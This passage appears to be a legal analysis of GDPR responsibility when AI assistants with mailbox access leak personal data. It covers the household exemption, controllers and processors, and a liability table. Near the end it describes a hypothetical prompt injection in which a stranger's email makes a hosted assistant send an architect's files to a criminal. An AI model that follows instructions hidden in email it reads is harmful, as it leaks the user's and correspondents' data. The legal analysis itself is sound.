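The GDPR does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activities. Someone who connects an assistant to their private mail therefore probably has no duties under the regulation to the friends who write to them, even if the choice was careless. Companies that provide the means for such activities are still bound by the regulation, so those friends may have a claim against the company that runs the assistant.

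The exemption doesn't cover the architect, because she uses her mailbox for work. But she doesn't necessarily need every client's consent, since consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. She could instead rely on her legitimate interest in running her business efficiently, provided that her clients' interests don't outweigh it. Her interest is more likely to prevail if the assistant sees only the messages it needs. The rules are stricter for health data and some other sensitive information, which people put in emails without warning.

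A client who consents still has the right to appropriate security. Anyone who suffers damage because a controller broke the rules can claim compensation, including a person who emailed the architect once and never became a client.

ETSI's standard uses the term "affected entities" for individuals who don't necessarily use a system. Operators must tell users how the system uses their data, but they have no matching duty to affected entities. The standard recommends that operators help affected entities after an incident, but doesn't require it.

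### Who is responsible for a leak

Under the GDPR, responsibility depends mostly on who decides how to use the data. For some common arrangements, the likely division is:

| Arrangement | The user | The organisation that deploys the agent | The company that runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private person uses a hosted assistant for personal mail | Probably exempt | None, unless the assistant's vendor is a separate company | Bound by the GDPR, though its exact role may be unclear |
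| The architect uses a hosted assistant for work | Controller | The architect herself | Usually her processor |
| An employee uses an assistant that the employer provides | Normally acts under the employer's authority | The employer is the controller | Usually the employer's processor |
| A private person runs OpenClaw at home with a hosted model | Probably exempt | None | Bound by the GDPR for the data it receives |

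A processor must provide its own security and follow the controller's instructions. If it uses the emails for its own purposes, such as training a model, it becomes a controller for that use. When both companies are responsible for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the companies then divide the cost.

The last arrangement leaves a gap. OpenClaw's developers choose its default settings, which affect security more than almost anything else. But people who write software and never handle the data that passes through it are neither controllers nor processors. Someone harmed by a leak may find that the user is exempt, the developers aren't covered, and the company that hosts the model did what the user's software requested.

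A processor is liable if it acts against the controller's lawful instructions. The Bulgarian case concerned a conventional break-in, so it didn't settle whether a processor does so when prompt injection makes its assistant leak data. Suppose a stranger's email makes a hosted assistant send the architect's files to a criminal. She never told the assistant to do that, so she could argue that the provider went against her instructions. The provider could reply that it ran the model as agreed, warned her about prompt injection, and left her to decide what to connect.

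The architect would face a similar question if a client sued her. She isn't responsible for a criminal's attack unless she made it possible by neglecting her own duties. The client would argue that she did so by giving the assistant ten years of correspondence and the power to write to anyone, after several governments had warned against this.
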